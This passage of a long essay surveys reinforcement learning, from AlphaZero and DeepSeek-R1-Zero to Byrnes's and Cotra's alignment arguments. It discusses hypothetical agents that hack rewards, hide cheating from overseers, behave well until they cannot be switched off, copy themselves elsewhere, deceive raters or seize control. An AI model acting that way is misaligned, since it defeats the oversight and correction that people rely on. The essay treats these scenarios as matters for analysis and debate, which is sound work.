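| System | Search or planning | World model | Where it practised | Reward set by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Tree search | The rules, supplied by people | Games against itself | Win, draw or loss |
| MuZero | Tree search | Learned | Games against itself, Atari games | Result or game score |
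| XLand agent | None when acting | Learned, as an aid to training | Generated tasks, chosen to be neither too easy nor too hard | Success at each task |
| Dreamer | Trains on imagined sequences | Learned | Minecraft with faster digging | 1 point per milestone |
| Discovered rule | None | None, only predictions without a fixed meaning | 57 Atari games | Game scores |

### Beyond the insect

Loosemore's claim that RL would stall at the level of an insect has failed as a prediction about tasks. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) lists systems that equalled or beat people at poker, the strategy games Stratego and StarCraft II, and the racing game Gran Turismo. Dreamer's nine days of training on one processor are also hard to reconcile with Loosemore's resource ladder, on which an artificial rat needs more computing power than the planet has. He could correctly answer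 that his rat had to survive in the real world, which is much more complex than Minecraft.

He could also repeat that the results come mainly from machinery other than reinforcement learning. This reply fits AlphaZero quite well, but it fits the later systems less well because they learned more of their machinery themselves. MuZero didn't need the rules for its search, and the discovered rule replaced one that people would have had to write.

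The reply is strongest for the two columns of the table that have changed least. Every system practised in a program that ran fast and could restart after a disaster, and people always decided what earned a reward. Silver and Sutton concede that agents of this kind never crossed the gap between simulated problems with precise rewards and open-ended reality, where the many possible rewards all seem badly defined.

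### The era of experience

In their paper, Silver and Sutton propose a way to cross that gap. They divide recent AI into an era of simulation, which produced AlphaZero, and an era of human data, which produced language models. Human data brought breadth, since text contains examples of almost every task. But they argue that a system that mostly imitates people is unlikely to go far beyond them, and that AI companies have used up, or soon will use up, most of the data that could improve a strong system. In the next era, which they call the era of experience, agents would produce their own data by acting, and the data would improve as the agents improved.

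"Welcome to the Era of Experience" gives the example of AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. It is a good example of an agent outgrowing its human data, but a weaker one of how such an agent would learn medicine or politics, where no program can check every step.

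The agents that Silver and Sutton imagine would keep learning from a continuous stream of experience, whereas most chatbots carry little or nothing over from one conversation to the next. A health assistant might follow someone's sleep and exercise for months and accept a bad week now for better health next year. The agents would act through sensors and software as well as conversation, and might think in forms quite unlike human language. Silver and Sutton point out that an agent that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and that only contact with the world could correct it.

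The most important change concerns reward. When companies train a language model on human ratings, a rater usually judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement and say it stops the system from finding ideas that the rater doesn't appreciate. They prefer grounded rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. For example, someone who eats a cake and says it tastes good provides a grounded reward, while an expert who approves the recipe after only reading it is prejudging. Exam results, carbon dioxide levels and profits could also serve as grounded rewards.

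As a user's goals change, so would the reward. Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could compute it from the agent's interactions with the user and the world. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward might take a form such as:

r = w₁ × steps walked + w₂ × hours slept − w₃ × resting heart rate

Suppose the agent urges its user to walk so much that she sleeps badly and reports feeling exhausted. Her feedback would raise w₂, and the agent would then pursue the new mixture. The system therefore learns at two levels. The agent maximises r, and the user's feedback adjusts r to keep her satisfied. Silver and Sutton say that a little human data could guide a great deal of independent learning this way.

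One difficulty is that the real world gives feedback slowly. AlphaZero could play millions of games in hours, but an agent that learns from a user's sleep gets one result a night, and one that learns from Spanish exam results may get one a year. Silver and Sutton mention this slowness as a safety benefit because it may limit how fast AI can improve itself. Trials of a new drug, for example, can't be finished overnight. But it also counts against their forecast that experience will soon dwarf human data. An agent could learn from many users at once, or practise inside a world model as Dreamer does, but errors in the model would then carry over into what it learns.

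The proposal also involves people more than its slogans suggest. Silver and Sutton say in a footnote that experience and human data aren't exact opposites, because a dog learns entirely from experience that includes people. An agent that learns from its users' conversation and feedback would get much of its knowledge from people, even if it never trained on a text corpus.

### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

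Silver has left DeepMind to pursue this programme at Ineffable Intelligence, a company in London. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he regards language models as fundamentally limited because they depend on human knowledge, and wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". This goal goes well beyond the 2025 paper, in which a health assistant learns partly from what its user tells it.

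In April 2026 the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed round ever in Europe (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). It has chosen Google Cloud to supply its computing power, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). Its new cofounders include Oh, who will run reinforcement learning. Kahn takes Oh's hiring as a sign that the company will use AI to automate some of its RL research.

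By September 2026 the news about Ineffable still covered money, computers and staff, with no research results to judge. Investors' confidence is evidence of Silver's reputation, which he earned mostly in simulated worlds, but it is little help in predicting whether his methods will work outside them.

Sutton has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. They want to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, according to *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast page from Sequoia Capital, which co-led Ineffable's funding round. Their target is a mind with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) that runs on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses.

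Sutton estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He considers having a goal and learning central to a mind, and he objects to the phrase "continual learning" because he thinks all learning is continual. Companies usually train a language model and then release it with its parameters fixed, which Sutton hardly counts as learning. The quarter is a loose figure, since nobody has a scale to measure it, but it shows that he expects most of the work to remain even with more text and larger models.

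Sutton and Javed base their case for continual learning on what they call the big world hypothesis. It holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent can only approximate it, and has to keep updating the approximation as its circumstances change. They also call synthetic data, which a program generates for training, "a big mistake". If they are right, AlphaZero's success is a poor guide to what comes next, because chess has fixed rules and a program can simulate it perfectly.

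A network that keeps learning is prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what it learned before. Sutton thinks the ideas behind continual backpropagation can cure this. The method, which he developed with colleagues at the University of Alberta, regularly replaces a few of the network's least useful units with fresh ones. But the evidence they published in *Nature* in 2024 mainly concerns another problem, that networks gradually lose the ability to learn. Without the method, a network's accuracy fell from 89% on early tasks to 77% on the 2,000th. Oak Lab's plan requires a network that stays able to learn, but that ability doesn't by itself prevent forgetting.

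### An agent that cares about people only as a means

Steven Byrnes, whose model of the brain also has RL at its centre, agrees that powerful AI will probably come from agents like these. He parts company with Silver and Sutton over what the agents would want. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that their plan would produce something like a human sociopath, indifferent to whether its users live or die. The argument runs roughly as follows:

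1. The user states a goal in words, but the reward has to be something that a program can compute, such as the number of steps on a fitness tracker.
2. A very capable agent can find ways to raise this number that the user would hate. It could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, force the user to exercise on pain of death, or bribe whoever marks the Spanish exam.
3. Adding the user's feedback to the reward doesn't help, because the agent can also get good feedback by pressuring or altering the user.
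4. Letting feedback choose among many possible rewards doesn't help either if every one of them leads to behaviour of this kind.
5. None of these rewards makes the user's welfare matter to the agent for its own sake.
6. The agent therefore cooperates as long as this serves its goal, and stops when it no longer does.

Byrnes supports the fifth step with the example of Ahmed, who is queuing for ice cream. Someone who sees him learns that he wants ice cream and that people who queue get some. This is useful to anyone who already likes ice cream, but gives no one else a reason to join the queue. Most people are also somewhat inclined to copy others, especially people they admire, and Byrnes thinks this comes from innate social drives. An agent without such drives could understand Ahmed perfectly without caring about his welfare.

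This applies Bensinger's point about knowing and caring to a specific design. It also explains why Byrnes finds the friendliness of today's language models somewhat reassuring but doesn't expect it to carry over to agents that learn mostly from reward. A model trained to predict human text picks up human behavior directly, including kindness. An agent that learns mostly from reward imitates people only if it is motivated to, and that depends on its rewards.

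Silver and Sutton have built many successful RL systems despite this problem. Byrnes credits what he calls the usual debugging loop, in which researchers train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if it misbehaves, and change the reward or the environment. He expects the loop to keep working for a while and to make companies a lot of money. It would fail once an agent could plan well enough to foresee that its programmers might switch it off, because it could then behave well until they no longer could.

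He also points out that a planning agent usually judges a new plan by its learned values, because the reward arrives only after it acts. Those values can differ from the reward. Many people don't want to become addicted, so they refuse an addictive drug that their brains would find highly rewarding. An agent's learned values might likewise favour something its programmers never rewarded, and if its plan is to copy itself to another computer, it is too late to correct the agent afterwards.

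The second and third steps of this argument are convincing for an agent that does maximise the measured quantity over a long period, and they resemble Cohen and colleagues' argument about the camera and the box. The fourth step, that every available reward is bad, is weaker. Byrnes supports it with examples and an offer to find the flaw in any reward function that someone writes down. That is a fair challenge to people who propose to build such an agent, but it doesn't prove that no safe reward exists. Byrnes thinks one probably does, since some people are both very capable and kind.

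In a follow-up, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes attributes much of the difficulty to people writing RL reward functions in code, not natural language. Silver and Sutton have a partial reply, because their reward would come from a neural network. A network that understood language could recognise that shaking a tracker isn't exercise, if it could see the shaking. Byrnes answers that an agent would still cheat a learned reward, but in different ways. This seems right when the agent is much cleverer than the network that judges it, but less obviously right when the two are evenly matched.

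### Correcting the reward in time

Silver and Sutton's best answer is that the reward doesn't have to be right at the start. They argue that people could correct a bad reward by trial and error, much as they adjust the goals they set for one another when someone games the system. They say that if an agent were told to make paperclips, people would show concern long before it used up the Earth, and those signs of concern would change its reward. They add that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver says he doesn't claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remains.

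A small example shows when correction works. Suppose the fitness agent has 100 days. Honest coaching earns 5 points a day and shaking the tracker earns 8. On day 10 the user notices the shaking and corrects the reward, so that only honest coaching earns points. An agent that can hide the shaking loses 1 point a day by doing so.

| What the agent does | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Coaches honestly | 100 × 5 = 500 |
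| Cheats openly | 10 × 8 + 90 × 5 = 530 |
| Cheats and hides it | 100 × 7 = 700 |

Cheating gains the agent only 30 points if it can't hide anything, so a modest penalty would deter it. The gain rises to 200 points if the agent can hide what it does, and a penalty it never expects to receive won't deter it. Silver and Sutton are therefore right about agents whose cheating people can see, but Byrnes is concerned with agents that hide it. The debugging loop may even make the problem worse by removing the visible cheats and leaving the hidden ones.

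It also matters what the agent maximises. If it maximises its score under today's formula, a user who changes the formula threatens its plans. If it maximises good feedback from the user, it can accept any change to the formula, but it has a reason to influence the feedback. Silver and Sutton mention that one could see human feedback as the agent's single overall objective, which would remove the first problem but create the second.

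They could make the plan safer by making it less ambitious. One option is the myopia that Cohen and colleagues considered, but an agent rewarded only for the next hour couldn't plan for someone's health next year. Byrnes notes that other DeepMind researchers, working on a method called MONA, want to prevent effective strategies that people can't understand, while Silver and Sutton look forward to them. Another option is to start from a language model and add experience later, as AlphaProof started from human proofs. The agent might then keep some of the human tendencies that Byrnes finds reassuring, at least until long training on reward removed them. But this would be a strange choice for a company that wants its AI to discover the foundations of knowledge for itself.

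A commenter on Byrnes's post was more hopeful, suggesting that companies may have to solve reward hacking to make their agents useful, and would then have the tools for alignment too. Byrnes replied that companies could train away flagrant lying with ordinary feedback and no new ideas. This is plausible, since an agent that fakes its results is a bad product. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to stop the cheating that customers notice, but a much weaker one to look for an agent that behaves well only while it waits for a chance to misbehave.

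## Language models: prediction first, reward second

Silver and Sutton want agents that learn mostly from their own experience, but the most general AI systems of 2026 began by learning from human writing. Companies first train a large neural network to predict text, then train it with rewards. People cite these models as evidence both that reward produces most of a system's abilities and that it contributes very little.

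### Two stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, the network is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training then adjusts the network to make the token that actually came next more probable. Suppose the text is "The squirrel buried the" and the next word is "nut". If the network gave "nut" a probability of 1/4, the word's surprisal, a measure of how improbable the network rated it, is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If training raises the probability to 1/2, the surprisal falls to 1 bit. To keep reducing surprisal across trillions of tokens, a network has to learn grammar, facts such as what squirrels bury, and some of the reasoning that connects one line of a proof to the next. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but doesn't reliably answer questions.

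In the second stage, the base model becomes the policy of a reinforcement learner. The state is the text so far, each action is a token, and a complete answer counts as one attempt. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For qualities such as helpfulness, companies usually train another network, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a judge would prefer. Between the two stages, many companies add supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples.

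A reward gives the learner much less information than a prediction target does. An attempt may contain thousands of tokens but receives a single reward. If that reward only marks the attempt right or wrong, it carries at most 1 bit. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the average is about 0.08 bits, because failure is the expected result. In pretraining, every token shows the network which of perhaps 100,000 possibilities was correct, which provides about 17 bits if the network assigned them all equal probability.

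The Chinese company DeepSeek has published figures for both stages of one model's training. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a base model that learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, followed by 10,400 steps of RL with 512 attempts in each, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. That is one attempt for every 2.8 million tokens of pretraining. This ratio overstates the difference in usefulness, because most of the information in a web page has nothing to do with mathematics, while a mark on a mathematics answer concerns exactly what the designers want to improve. Even so, it shows why developers teach a network English by having it predict text rather than by marking its essays.

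### LeCun's cake

Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, made this argument famous in a 2016 lecture. He compared intelligence to a cake. Unsupervised learning, such as predicting the next part of a video, was the cake itself, supervised learning was the icing, and RL was the cherry on top. He estimated that RL provides a few bits for some samples, while prediction provides millions of bits per sample.

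The comparison was a good forecast of how companies would train language models, but LeCun thinks these models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. He left Meta, Facebook's parent company, in late 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, which develops world models.

LeCun's main complaint is that text leaves out most of what a child learns about the physical world. In his talks he estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 million bytes a second, the child has received roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as a large language model gets from its training text. He wants a network to predict an abstract description of what will happen next, without details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of every leaf. An agent could then use the network's predictions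 to search for actions likely to achieve its goal. He would use RL only when a plan fails, to correct the network or the agent's estimate of how good an outcome is.

The comparison of bytes is weaker than it looks because most of those bytes contain nothing new, since one moment of vision is almost identical to the next. Children born blind also grow up intelligent without any visual input. LeCun's case is stronger for robots than for mathematics, where language models have become very good without any visual experience. Sutton objects that language models lack a goal and don't learn from experience, whereas LeCun would keep prediction as the main way of learning and change what the network predicts.

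### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek's experiment is a good test of the cherry because it left out the icing. The company took a base model with 671 billion parameters, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and trained it with RL straight away, without worked examples. It called the result R1-Zero. Each training step went as follows:

1. The model received 32 questions, with an instruction to write out its reasoning and then its answer.
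2. It made 16 attempts at each question.
3. A program checked the final answers, by comparing them with the known solution or by running tests on code. A separate reward encouraged the model to use the required format.
4. Another calculation compared each attempt's reward r with the rewards of the other attempts at the same question:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

5. An update made the tokens in attempts with a positive A more likely and those in attempts with a negative A less likely, while a penalty discouraged the model from drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

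Leaving out the format reward, suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is 1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. Every token in an attempt gets the same A, so a useless detour in a solution that ends correctly gets credit along with the useful steps, just as a blunder in a won game did in Michie's matchboxes. DeepSeek could have trained a second network to estimate the value of a half-finished answer, but this would have required much more computing power, and such estimates are hard to make when the model may revise its reasoning later.

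If all 16 attempts fail, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. A base model that succeeds 1% of the time gets at least one right answer in about 15% of groups of 16, which is enough to begin learning. A network with random parameters would produce strings of unrelated tokens and practically never get a reward. This is the same problem as in the corridor with ten doors per cell, and here pretraining solves it by making the reward reachable.

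During training, R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the model answered each question 16 times and gave its most common answer, it scored 86.7%. The first version of DeepSeek's paper reported the final average as 71.0%, the figure that *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes. The model's answers also grew longer during training. It checked its steps more often, tried other approaches, and interrupted one solution to note an "aha moment".

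DeepSeek took this as a sign that the right incentives are enough for a model to develop advanced strategies by itself. But Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found the same kind of "aha moment" in DeepSeek-V3-Base before any RL. DeepSeek reports in an appendix that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and hence many examples of reasoning, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. RL clearly made self-checking more common and more useful, but the model had probably learned to do it from text.

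The results also depended on having a reliable checker. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training because their correctness is hard to determine automatically. R1-Zero mixed English with Chinese and was poor at general writing, so the company trained a second model, R1, adding worked examples and reward models for helpfulness and safety. The last round of RL took 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference-based rewards in only the final 400 because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

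Smaller models gained more from imitating a larger model's answers than from learning through their own attempts. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* reports that a model with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0% on the same examination after large-scale RL, while a model of the same size scored 72.6% after distillation, or training to imitate the larger R1's answers.

### One attempt or 256

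Whether R1-Zero learned something new depends partly on how one measures ability. Researchers often use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose that on each attempt, a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a test. Suppose also that an RL-trained model has a 60% chance per attempt on 80% of the problems, but never solves the rest.

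| Attempts per problem | Base model | RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 48% |
| 10 | 10% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 80% |
| 161 | 80.2% | 80% |
| 256 | 92% | 80% |

With one attempt, the RL-trained model is 48 times as good, but from 161 attempts onward the base model solves more problems. Both scores are valid, but the better model depends on the use. The RL-trained model is better for a student who needs one answer to hand in. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs might prefer the base model, since she can discard 255 failures and keep the success. Without a checker, the base model's 92% is of little use, because someone would have to find the two or three right answers among 256.

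A high pass@k also doesn't prove that a model already had an ability in any interesting sense. If k is large enough, a program that picks tokens at random will write any given proof. An untrained AlphaZero choosing moves at random would have a tiny chance of playing a perfect game, but nobody concludes that it could already play Go. Pass@k is informative only when k is small enough that someone could make that many attempts in practice.

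### What Yue and colleagues found

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare RL-trained models from several families with the base models they started from. The tests covered mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures, with up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained counterpart at 128 attempts.

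Yue and colleagues also followed a smaller model as it trained on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others:

| RL steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Test problems, 1 attempt | Test problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

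Scores for one attempt rise while scores for 256 attempts slowly fall, much as in the invented example. After step 150, most of the gain with one attempt is on training problems, so some of it probably doesn't carry over to new problems.

On the 30 AIME problems, the base model solved 23 at least once and its RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. The base model also gave a high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but did not add new ones. They suggest that pretraining helps RL by leading the model to sensible attempts, but also limits it, because the model rarely tries anything far from those attempts and most of what it does try there is nonsense that earns no reward.

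The base models may have reached some right answers by lucky guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer to a problem about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to some of the hardest problems, and found at least one valid solution for most of them. Their standard may have been generous, though. One solution they print as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905, and the two mistakes cancel out. Still, guessing can't explain everything, because the base models also caught up in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

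Distillation gave a different result from RL. A model trained to imitate R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts, which Yue and colleagues take to mean that it had learned new ways of reasoning from its teacher. But R1 had gone through large-scale RL, so some of what the smaller model learned by imitation may originally have come from reward.

Yue and colleagues studied then-current RL methods on models with at most 32 billion parameters and left open whether much longer training would change the outcome. They also suggested better exploration and tasks with many rounds of interaction, in which the model sees the effects of each action before choosing the next.

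### Longer training and harder puzzles

In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) report that longer training produced strategies the base model didn't find even with extensive sampling. The gains appeared on tasks where the base model had been weak, such as puzzles about letters drawn on a grid.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) provides a sharper test, using puzzles based on the programming game Manufactoria. A model with 4 billion parameters failed to solve any of 100 test puzzles completely, even with 128 attempts at each, so ordinary RL would have had nothing to reward. The researchers first gave partial reward for each test case that a program passed, and only later required a complete solution. After training on 742 similar puzzles, the model solved all 100.

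This result is hard to explain as the model becoming more likely to do what it could already do, at least within any practical number of attempts. But the researchers had to design the puzzles and partial rewards to make it possible, much as Hafner's team designed milestones for Dreamer in Minecraft. The new skill also had limits. In related tests, models did fairly well on new combinations of skills they had practised, but scored close to zero when a problem required a qualitatively different solution.

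*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers an explanation that fits both sets of results. In its controlled experiments, RL increased the number of problems a model could solve in 128 attempts only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the RL problems were at the edge of what the model could do. On familiar mathematics, the base model already finds most solutions if it tries often enough, so RL mainly makes it more reliable. On problems that are far too hard, the model never gets a reward to learn from. Yue and colleagues tested mostly familiar kinds of problem, while the problems in *RL Grokking Recipe* were chosen to be unfamiliar.

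### Can reward combine old skills into new ones?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, describe how greater reliability on individual steps could turn into a new ability. If a model has a 0.3 chance of getting each step of a five-step problem right, its chance of solving the whole problem is 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. If RL raises the chance for each step to 0.7, the chance of solving the problem becomes 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it now solves about one in six of these problems instead of almost none.

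To test this, they invented algebra problems in four systems, one of them based on the moves of a Rubik's cube. They trained the models with RL on single-operation problems only, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. Success on the longer problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the individual steps, at between 0.69 and 0.96. The models also got worse at some problems during training, because RL increases the average reward and can weaken a rare skill while improving a common one.

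Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if the model fails it 128 times in a row. By this standard, the ability in their example isn't clearly new. A model with a success rate of 0.0024 would have about a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, and about a 92% chance in the 1,024 attempts that Yue and colleagues sometimes allowed. So even if both groups agreed on the model's success rate, Wang and colleagues could call the skill new while Yue and colleagues called it old.

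Yuan, Chen and colleagues make a stronger claim in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, a 2026 conference paper. They first taught a model simple operations on strings of letters, then used RL to train it to combine them. For example, if f writes a string twice and g reverses it, then f(g(ab)) is "baba". They report that the model also learned to solve longer combinations than it had practised, and that training it to predict worked solutions to the same problems didn't have this effect. If that result holds generally, the reward contributes something that imitation doesn't.

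Other experiments show that this kind of learning is fragile:

- *OMEGA* (2025) trained models with RL on pairs of mathematical skills separately. They often reached more than 69% on each skill but mostly failed when a problem required both.
- *Select and Improve* (2026) found that RL extended the skill to problems with three to five parts only if the model had already imitated some two-part solutions. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part. The paper notes that this conflicts with what Yuan and colleagues found.
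- In a study of the number game Countdown, in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models used familiar sub-calculations in arrangements they hadn't seen in training. They stayed weak on certain lopsided arrangements.

These results may conflict less than they seem. Wang's algebra problems show the model which operations to carry out, so it only has to avoid mistakes. In the *OMEGA* problems, the model has to work out how two ideas fit together, and practising each idea separately doesn't teach that. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that practising single skills may not be enough, but finds that practising combinations improves the single skills too.

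If so, rewarding combinations directly should work better. *Composition-RL* (2026) found evidence for this by training models on pairs of mathematics problems, joined so that the answer to the first became part of the second, and testing them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 69%, compared with 40% for the same model trained on the original problems. A model with 30 billion scored 78%, compared with 58%.

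So Roitblat's objection that rewards can only select among existing alternatives is too simple for these models. Selection can make skills reliable enough to combine, and reward can then select among the combinations. But all these models started with skills learned from text or examples, and none of the experiments shows RL building a mathematical reasoner from scratch.

A model can give better answers after RL without reasoning better. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained models on 40 kinds of puzzle and cut their written reasoning short at different points to see whether the answer changed. On 19 of the 40, the reasoning had less influence on the answer after RL than before. Where the reasoning mattered little, models trained to answer directly improved about as much. The reward depended only on the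 answer, so training didn't require the model to rely on its written reasoning. A small amount of supervised fine-tuning on good reasoning before RL largely fixed the problem.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

Most of these tests give the model a clearly stated problem. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how well AI systems handle novelty, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to measure something closer to what Silver and Sutton have in mind. Each of its environments is a small game without instructions, so the system has to act, watch what changes, and work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them.

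At the release in March, the best AI system scored 0.50%. The foundation later reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. The March result therefore didn't prove that language models can't learn unfamiliar rules.

The score depends on the harness as well as the model. The harness is the software that shows the model the game, stores its notes and passes on its actions. The 62.7% comes from a standard harness used for every company's model. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with another harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context. Better memory handling, which Loosemore would call extra machinery, therefore raised the score by 37 points without changing the model's parameters.

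Yue and colleagues expected RL to add more on interactive tasks, but the scores alone aren't enough to credit the rest of the rise to RL, because new models also have better pretraining, more computing power and more time to think. A system that works out the rules of a game during the test is also not applying RL's textbook update rule. Like the XLand agent, it can adapt using what is in its memory while its parameters stay fixed. Earlier training may have taught it to explore this way, and that training could have involved prediction, reward or both.

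### Why both sides claim these systems

People who think reward is central can point to R1-Zero. Its base model had been trained on almost all the text DeepSeek could give it, and still scored 15.6% on the examination. Training with a few million right-or-wrong marks raised this to 77.9%, without anyone showing the model how to solve the problems. In some experiments, RL also taught models to solve problems they had failed in all 128 attempts. On this view, a base model can generate many things to try, but it can carry out long tasks only after it learns from reward which of them work.

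People who think other ingredients matter more than RL can cite the same experiment. Without training on the 14.8 trillion tokens, every answer would have scored zero. A model trained on those tokens without RL still knows a great deal, writes fluently and solves some hard problems given enough attempts. A commenter on Loosemore's essay proposed a similar compromise in 2016.

The comparison supports the second group's view of where the abilities come from, but reward still matters. If a model can produce both a careful proof and a confident mistake, training that makes one of them 50 times more likely largely determines which one its users get. As with the chess program rewarded for losing, reward can greatly affect what a model does with abilities it mostly got elsewhere. We can't infer from this what motives, if any, the training gives the model.

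Language models also provide little evidence about whether "Reward is enough" was right. Silver and colleagues allowed agents to start with knowledge, so the success of pretraining doesn't refute their hypothesis about what intelligence is for. But they also conjectured that agents would become generally intelligent by learning from their own experience, whereas language models learned first from text written by millions of people. Testing that conjecture would require an agent like R1-Zero that reached a similar level without the human text, which Ineffable Intelligence has set out to build.

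## Whether an AI trained by reward comes to want reward

RL raised R1-Zero's exam scores, but we can't infer from the scores what the model was trying to get, if anything. This matters for friendliness because an agent that wants reward has a reason to seize whatever supplies it, unlike an agent that only wants to reach the exit of the corridor. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued that agents like AIXI would have this reason.

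Reward hacking is a behaviour, and reward-seeking, or wanting the reward itself, is one possible motive for it. A student who copies his homework may want the mark, but he may also be lazy, or copying because his friends do. Similarly, we can see a language model cheat on a programming test, but we have to infer its motive.

### Working out what gets rewarded

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, gave the fullest argument that a capable system would aim at its reward. Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, a 2022 essay, imagines a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex. Magma builds the most powerful model it can, and its safety work consists of finding bad behaviour and training it away. Cotra doesn't claim that companies will be this careless. She wants to know what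 would happen if they were. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Alex first learns to predict data and imitate people. RL then trains it on a huge variety of tasks, with much of the reward coming from human judgement.
2. To do well on all of them, Alex has to understand the world broadly and make creative plans.
3. It therefore also understands its own position. It knows that it is a model in training, who rates its work, and what mistakes the raters tend to make. Cotra calls this situational awareness.
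4. Because raters make mistakes, a dishonest answer sometimes earns more than an honest one. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have earned more by keeping quiet about the Earth's motion round the Sun.
5. Training therefore favours a policy of doing whatever looks best to the raters. Cotra calls this playing the training game.
6. Once many copies of Alex are at work in the world, people can no longer follow what they do. At some point Alex can get more reward by taking control of it than by pleasing anyone.

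Suppose honesty and playing the game each earn 1 point on 980 of 1,000 tasks, but the raters are wrong about the other 20, where only playing the game earns the point. Honesty then gets 980 points and playing the game gets 1,000. If Magma finds and corrects 15 of the raters' mistakes, the difference shrinks to 5 points. If it corrects all 20, the two policies tie, and the reward still doesn't favour honesty. Penalties for a failed attempt to take control have a similar weakness, because an AI can also avoid them by waiting until an attempt would succeed.

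This argument assumes that training searches for the highest-scoring policy and is good enough to find it. Cotra thinks it would be rash to expect that training powerful enough to produce Alex would be too weak to move it away from an honest policy that scores lower.

The argument does not settle what the agent wants. An agent could play the training game because it wants reward, or because it wants something else and needs to get through training first. Cotra accepts this, noting that evolution selected people for reproduction but they ended up wanting companionship, money and prestige. She thinks Alex would probably try to take over in either case, since people who can retrain it or switch it off stand in the way of most ambitions. Much like Omohundro's argument about self-protection, her forecast of a takeover therefore depends mainly on Alex having ambitious long-term aims, and it could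 be right even if no AI ever wanted reward.

"Reward" could also mean several things to Alex. It might care about the number stored in Magma's computers, which would give it a reason to edit the records. It might care about people entering a high number, which would give it a reason to threaten the staff, or about people believing that it does good work, which would give it a reason to deceive them. In each version, the prediction is that a more capable model will cheat more skilfully and only where nobody will notice.

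### A multiplier on habits

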